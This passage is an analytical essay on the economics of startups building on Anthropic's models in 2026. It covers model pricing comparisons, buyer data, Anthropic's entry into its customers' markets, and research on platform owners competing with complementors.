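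Most startups would do better to pay a hosting company for each request. Zhipu's own API costs $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, according to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today June 22 2026* (2026). If the model reads four tokens for every one it writes, $21,600 buys about 11 billion tokens. A startup that pays by the request depends on a supplier again, but several companies can host the same model, so the startup can switch suppliers without changing its instructions.

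The table compares GLM-5.2 with two Claude models on SWE-bench Pro, a public test of how well models fix real software. Fable's prices come from *The Weekly Inference*, the law firm Steptoe's newsletter. As in the section on Cursor, the last column assumes a hypothetical task in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 100,000.

| Model | Test score | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of the task |
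|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | $10 / $50 | $25.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | $5 / $25 | $12.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.1% | $1.40 / $4.40 | $3.24 |

If these scores carried over to a startup's own work, Fable would cost about $22 more per task than GLM-5.2 and would fail about 18 fewer tasks in every hundred. The extra spending would be worthwhile if each failure cost more than about $120 to fix. That might buy an hour or two of a programmer's time in San Francisco, or a full day in Bengaluru. Amodei's claim is therefore more plausible for American companies, and for work such as law where mistakes are expensive, than for many of the founders Kamath speaks to. If GLM-5.2 does worse in practice than its score implies, as Amodei's warning about public tests suggests it might, Fable would be worth buying even when failures cost less than that to fix.

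Buyers' behaviour in the summer of 2026 only partly supports his claim. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, examined OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models easily. In the week of 10 August, six models handled 80 per cent of the traffic. By his measure, they offered 77 per cent of the best available quality for a fortieth of Fable's price. An earlier analysis, CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), found that Chinese labs' share of the tokens had risen from 15 to 52 per cent in a year. But token share can overstate revenue share. If every other lab charged ten times as much per token, the Chinese labs' 52 per cent would bring in about 10 per cent of the revenue. OpenRouter probably also attracts developers who care about price more than most.

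The payments company Ramp has billing data from 70,000 businesses, a better sample of ordinary buyers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Opus 4.8 took 28 per cent of their spending on Anthropic's models in July. He ranks Fable third, at 8.3 per cent, behind Sonnet 4.6, whereas Tunguz gives Fable 11 per cent. On either figure, most of Anthropic's customers were not paying for its best public model. Price only partly explains this, because Fable also had strict filters and the data storage rule, and had just been unavailable for more than two weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most expensive mainstream model, did much better. It cost $5 and $30 per million tokens and handled about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens. Many buyers were evidently willing to pay for a top model at Sol's price and far fewer at Fable's, so the range in which price hardly matters may be quite narrow.

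Anthropic itself had planned to take Fable out of its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but under pressure on price it made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans on 20 July. Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) attributes the change to competition from Sol.

Companies that build applications have mostly used a mix of models. According to Steptoe's newsletter, Harvey's newest addition in July was Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model than Opus or Fable. Harvey has also worked with Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, on a system in which a GLM model does the legal work with advice from Opus. The AI Daily Brief reports that this system beat Opus alone at a fraction of the cost. When OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Astra, Harvey used it for drafting, which is the behaviour Amodei predicted. If Anthropic withdrew Opus, the GLM part of Harvey's system would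 keep running, but the lawyers would get worse answers.

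## Anthropic as supplier and competitor

Harvey buys models from Anthropic and competes with Anthropic's legal tools. Many other companies ended up in the same position during 2026, as Anthropic launched finished products in more of its customers' fields. Amodei had told Kamath that Anthropic would not promise to stay out of those fields, but founders still had to judge how much of his advice was salesmanship.

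### From February to July

Anthropic was already moving into new markets when Kamath published the interview. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) lists five Anthropic announcements that moved share prices sharply within four weeks, starting with the legal plugin. On 20 February Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, and shares in the internet security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare fell 8 per cent. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing code, fell 25 per cent. Three days later Anthropic published a blog post about automating work on banks' old code, and IBM lost $31 billion in market value on its worst day since October 2000.

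As with the legal plugin, these falls reflect investors' fears more than lost business, and investors soon changed their minds. FactSet, which had fallen more than 10 per cent on 3 February, rallied on 24 February, when Anthropic launched tools that FactSet had helped to build. Investors apparently thought a company was safer as Anthropic's partner than as an outsider, which gives Anthropic some power over companies that want to become partners.

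In June, The Information counted 13 industry-specific tools that Anthropic had introduced since Claude Code in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026). That is about one every five weeks. The latest tools, from May, were for finance, law and small businesses. The Information also reported that Anthropic used to warn customers before launching a product that might compete with theirs, but no longer always did.

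The lack of warning about launches probably hurt startups more than Anthropic's refusal to make promises. A startup that hears in March about a product due in June can drop a feature Anthropic is about to copy, or finish one that Anthropic has no plans to include. But warnings had also become harder to give, because once a blog post could move IBM's shares so far, telling a listed customer about a launch in advance meant giving it information that its staff could trade on.

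Anthropic also drew complaints when it released Claude Fable 5 that month, because it reduced the model's performance for customers who were using it to develop their own AI software or hardware. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Anthropic did this quietly and, after a public backlash, agreed to at least tell customers when they were getting a weaker model.

"AI software" could mean nearly everything that startups build on Claude, or only the work of training models. Cursor and Harvey train models, so they had reason to worry under either meaning, while a startup that just sends contracts to Claude had reason to worry only under the broader one. The secrecy was bad for both kinds of company, because a startup whose tests go badly needs to know whether its own instructions are at fault or its supplier has switched it to something worse.

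Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had predicted in April that model makers would soon keep their most powerful models for themselves and leave everyone else with smaller ones. His firm invests in application startups, so he has a stake in the subject too. Fable only partly fits his prediction, because Anthropic put it on general sale and restricted one type of use. But that use is work Anthropic does itself, and its own engineers presumably kept the full version.

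The complaints grew after Anthropic said it would try to discover new drugs. BetaKit's *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, the head of the data software company Palantir, told CNBC that businesses should ask whether they were paying Anthropic twice, once for tokens and again with their data. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, agreed and said Anthropic had gone from supplier to competitor before. Figma, which makes design software and had worked with Anthropic on AI tools, was reportedly surprised when Anthropic launched Claude Design. BetaKit notes that Karp and Sacks both have interests in Anthropic's competitors.

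Karp's charge is weak if he meant that Anthropic trains on its business customers' data, because its commercial terms have long ruled that out for the API. But Anthropic can find promising markets without reading anyone's prompts. It bills its customers, so it knows when legal startups have tripled their spending. The engineers it lends to customers also come back knowing how a bank or a retailer works. Semafor observed in July that a suspicious customer could see such help as reconnaissance.

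Semafor named Figma and Harvey as the companies hurt most by Anthropic's products. That was premature for Harvey, which more than doubled its customers between March and September. The complaints are good evidence that companies distrusted Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that they had lost sales to it.

### The October statement

On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), which a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. The same day, Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026) reported that Anthropic says it may compete with application-layer startups "from time to time" in "select categories". The phrases sound like those of a prospectus, which lawyers word cautiously because investors can sue over important omissions.

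"From time to time" understates a pace of one new industry tool every five weeks. "Select categories" is fairer, because Anthropic has not entered every field, but a founder can't tell from it which categories to avoid. Amodei was more specific in February, when he named two fields that he thought Anthropic would leave alone. By October the company had a biology laboratory, the eight people from Coefficient Bio and a product for financial advisers, so the vaguer wording was more accurate.

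Amodei told Kamath that access to models would not become a commodity, but commoditisation was the first risk that Anthropic described to investors in its prospectus, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A company has to disclose even risks that it expects to avoid, so Amodei may have sincerely believed what he told Kamath. But the risk gives Anthropic a strong reason to sell finished products. If several labs' models became interchangeable, competition would push API prices down towards the cost of running them, and more of the profit would go to companies whose products customers found hard to leave.

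Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation offers startups little protection. The company must consider people "materially affected" by its conduct, who might well include a founder whose market it enters. But Anthropic is registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue over how it balances the different interests.

### Anthropic's case for an open platform

Katelyn Lesse and Angela Jiang, who lead the team that builds Anthropic's developer platform, gave the company's side on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*. Jiang said that Anthropic tries to offer the same building blocks to its own product teams and to outside companies. Lesse added that her team often gives some customers early access to a new feature while trying it out inside Anthropic, because a feature designed around Anthropic's own staff may not suit anyone else.

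They mainly argue that nobody knows what AI products will look like in a year. Two years ago, Jiang said, everyone expected people to use AI through chat, and now everyone talks about agents. She doesn't think only Anthropic can find the next form, so Anthropic gains by letting many others experiment. She compared AI to electricity, which changed so much because everyone could plug into it.

Anthropic can cite some practical examples of openness. It gave the industry the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software, and its format for "skills", which are stored instructions for particular tasks. Companies that use its managed agents can run them on computers from Cloudflare, Vercel and others. Lesse described helping a customer whose Claude agents had to work with agents built on other companies' models.

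The openness does not extend to other labs' models. Jiang was willing to build a model router that sends hard tasks to an expensive Claude model and easy ones to a cheaper one, but she had little interest in sending any to another lab. Lesse gave the technical reason that a harness works best when its makers tune it to one family of models. She may be right, but tuning also makes it harder for a customer to leave, and it leaves room for independent companies to offer a choice of models. PYMNTS lists that choice, better industry knowledge and better records of what the AI did among the advantages that application companies now advertise over Anthropic.

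Jiang's account of how Anthropic chooses fields is more useful to a founder than the October statement. Sometimes Anthropic wants to demonstrate a new way of working, as with Claude Design, which she said was meant to show that Claude could make designs by writing code. Anthropic also considers the size of a market and prefers work that is "token hungry", where finishing one step makes the user want to do another. Coding fits because a developer who has just added a feature immediately thinks of the next, whereas someone who asks how to change her address on a payroll system leaves once she has the answer. Finally, Anthropic chooses some business functions because it wants to reach their buyers, and Jiang named finance and law.

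The explanation for Claude Design would do little to reassure Figma, which would lose the same revenue from a canceled subscription whether Anthropic meant to enter the market or only to make a point. Anthropic's preference for work that uses many tokens is also awkward for successful startups, because the growing use that founders want makes their field attractive to Anthropic.

The platform team also turns its customers' common problems into products. Lesse said many customers were separately building the same things, such as secure spaces for agents to run in and ways to resume an interrupted session. Anthropic packaged these as Claude Managed Agents. Shopify and the payments company Block had each built an internal assistant that employees could call on at work, and Anthropic then sold its own version, Claude Tag. Most customers probably welcomed not having to build these tools themselves,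 but a startup that sold the same tools would have lost its market.

Jiang was more specific than Amodei about what a startup can keep. She advised companies to delete any part of a harness that only steers the model from one step to the next, because newer models do that unaided. She thought specialised checking would last longer, particularly in law and finance, where a small mistake can be expensive and customers may choose a product for how it catches errors. She called giving a model more background information "a little overdone" as an advantage, since any harness can do it, but said a company that owned the data was "uniquely qualified". A contracts startup could apply this advice by spending less time on prompts and more on finding which clauses Claude misreads.

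Anthropic has also helped startups directly. Its startup programme has offered free API credits and higher usage limits to companies backed by partner investors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, one of Anthropic's investors, set up the $100 million Anthology Fund with Anthropic, and startups in the fund also received $25,000 in credits. At the prices used earlier for Claude Opus 4.8, that would pay for 2,000 of the $12.50 coding tasks. Credits help a company with no revenue, but the company then writes and tests its first product on Claude and may not want to redo that work when the credits run out.

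On 14 May 2026, two days after releasing its 12 legal plugins, Anthropic published a guide for founders. Its introduction, *The founder's playbook*, divides a startup's life into four stages, from idea to growth. It says the guide will help founders test whether a problem is real, study competitors, keep AI-written code secure and tell lasting demand from early hype, and will include a chart of when to use Claude's chat, Cowork and Claude Code. The introduction does not mention moats, which is odd because Amodei had put a moat at the centre of his advice three months earlier. It also does not mention what to do if Anthropic enters the founder's market.

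### What Anthropic risks by competing

Anthropic has a commercial reason to hold back from competing with its customers. Suppose a startup sells $10 million of software a year and pays Anthropic $4 million of that for Claude. Anthropic launches a rival at the same price and wins half the customers. It gains $5 million in sales and loses $2 million in API fees. If the startup then moves the rest of its work to Google, Anthropic loses another $2 million and is only $1 million ahead, before the cost of building and selling the product. If distrust also drives away other customers who together spend more than $1 million, Anthropic would have done better to stay out.

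This restraint depends on customers being able to switch to a supplier that doesn't compete with them. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sell legal products too, so a legal startup that left Anthropic in protest would probably buy from another competitor.

A customer's bargaining power with Anthropic also depends on its size. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers that spent at least $100,000 each over the year to September contributed $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of its revenue, which implies a total of about $35 billion. A startup that spends $200,000 a year accounts for roughly one dollar in every 176,000 of that total. Unlike a new startup, one of the five largest customers could probably demand notice before Anthropic launched a competing product.

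### Evidence from Amazon and Android

Older platforms have had the same conflict for years. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with complementors*, looked at about 164,000 products that other companies were selling on Amazon's website. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling about 3 per cent of them itself.

Amazon tended to choose products that were already successful and was less likely to choose those that needed more effort from the seller to grow. Shoppers benefited from its entry through lower shipping costs, and demand for the products rose. The affected sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon.

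Amazon favors popular products, much as Anthropic's Jiang favors big markets that use many tokens. Amazon is also reluctant to take on products that need a lot of work, which resembles Amodei's reasons for avoiding biology and finance. The study therefore supports his advice to find something laborious, but it also suggests that success makes even a laborious field more tempting to enter.

The 3 per cent figure is much less useful to an AI startup. Even Amazon would have entered about 17 per cent of the products after five years if it had kept entering 3 per cent of the remaining ones every ten months, and the share would have been higher for popular products. Amazon also has to find a supplier and buy stock for each product. Anthropic released 11 plugins in one day in January, and a single legal plugin can compete with dozens of startups.

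Sellers may react before the platform owner does anything. In *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, Wen and Zhu (2019) studied developers of Android apps as Google, which owns Android, became more likely to enter their markets. Compared with developers who faced no such threat, they updated the threatened apps about 5 per cent less and raised prices by about 2 per cent. They put more effort into new apps and apps that Google did not threaten. Wen and Zhu point out that this may have reduced waste, because many of the threatened apps had similar features.

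Amodei's refusal to make a promise could have a similar effect, since founders know that Anthropic might enter their market but not which markets it will choose. But Google threatened particular kinds of app, so developers could move to other kinds. Anthropic can turn a general model into a product for almost any office job, so a startup that switches from contract review to recruitment may have to compete with Anthropic there too. Many startups also have only one product. Raising the price would be risky for a wrapper whose customers already subscribe to Claude.

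A platform owner's entry can also be followed by more innovation. Foerderer, Kude, Mithas and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, followed 6,620 Android apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. They compared photography apps with similar apps unaffected by the launch. Google's entry made photography apps 9.6 per cent more likely to release a major update. They attributed this mostly to the attention Google drew to photo apps, and found little sign that developers were racing to keep up with Google. Larger developers with a wider range of apps benefited most.

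This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the one about threats. The launch of a popular Google app brought in users who then wanted other photo tools, while a threat only gives developers a reason to hold back.

Legal software in 2026 looks a little like the Google Photos case. After Anthropic's plugin got law firms talking about AI, Harvey, already the best-known specialist, added customers quickly. But Harvey was growing fast before the plugin, and there was no unaffected group of legal startups to compare it with. The extra updates in the Google Photos case also don't show that photo app developers profited, since they might have worked harder and earned less.

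The biggest difference between the two industries is that Anthropic sells its customers the most expensive part of their product, whereas Google did not charge photo apps for every picture they edited. Anthropic can therefore influence a rival's costs as well as compete for its users. It can also cut the rival off, as it did with Windsurf. But an AI startup can buy from several labs at once, while an Android developer had few other places to sell.

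Because Anthropic can enter a market with little investment, it can also leave easily. Jiang said that her colleagues test many products internally, drop most of them after a couple of weeks, and are willing to throw away something that worked well for a year. This approach suits a company exploring what its models can do, but a law firm choosing a system for the next five years might prefer a supplier that sells only that product.

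### Who gains from the advice

Amodei's advice to have a moat is sound regardless of who gives it. Anthropic gains a little when founders follow it, because a startup that survives keeps buying tokens, but the founders gain far more. Warren Buffett, who had no such interest, used the same image in his 1986 letter to shareholders to describe an insurer whose costs were lower than its competitors'.

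Amodei refused to promise that Anthropic would stay out of its customers' markets. This is the most trustworthy part of what he said, because it gave customers a reason to buy elsewhere, and an unscrupulous salesman would have made the promise or changed the subject.

The advice to keep building on each new release is harder to separate from Anthropic's interests. It can be good advice, since better models did make Cursor's agents possible. But Anthropic also earns API fees from startups that fail, at least until they close. It sells to both Harvey and Legora, so it has little at stake in which one wins, while a founder depends on a single company. If 100 people start legal AI companies on Claude and only three of the companies last, Anthropic may still do well.

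Amodei's remarks that discouraged founders from worrying about their supplier deserve the most caution, because Anthropic gains most from them. They include his reassurances about biology and finance and his claim that only the smartest model matters in the long term.

An adviser with nothing to sell would probably also have discussed how founders could protect themselves against the supplier itself, such as with a notice period in the contract. She might have suggested asking Anthropic whether it planned a product in the founder's field. The answer might not have been binding, but there would have been no harm in asking.
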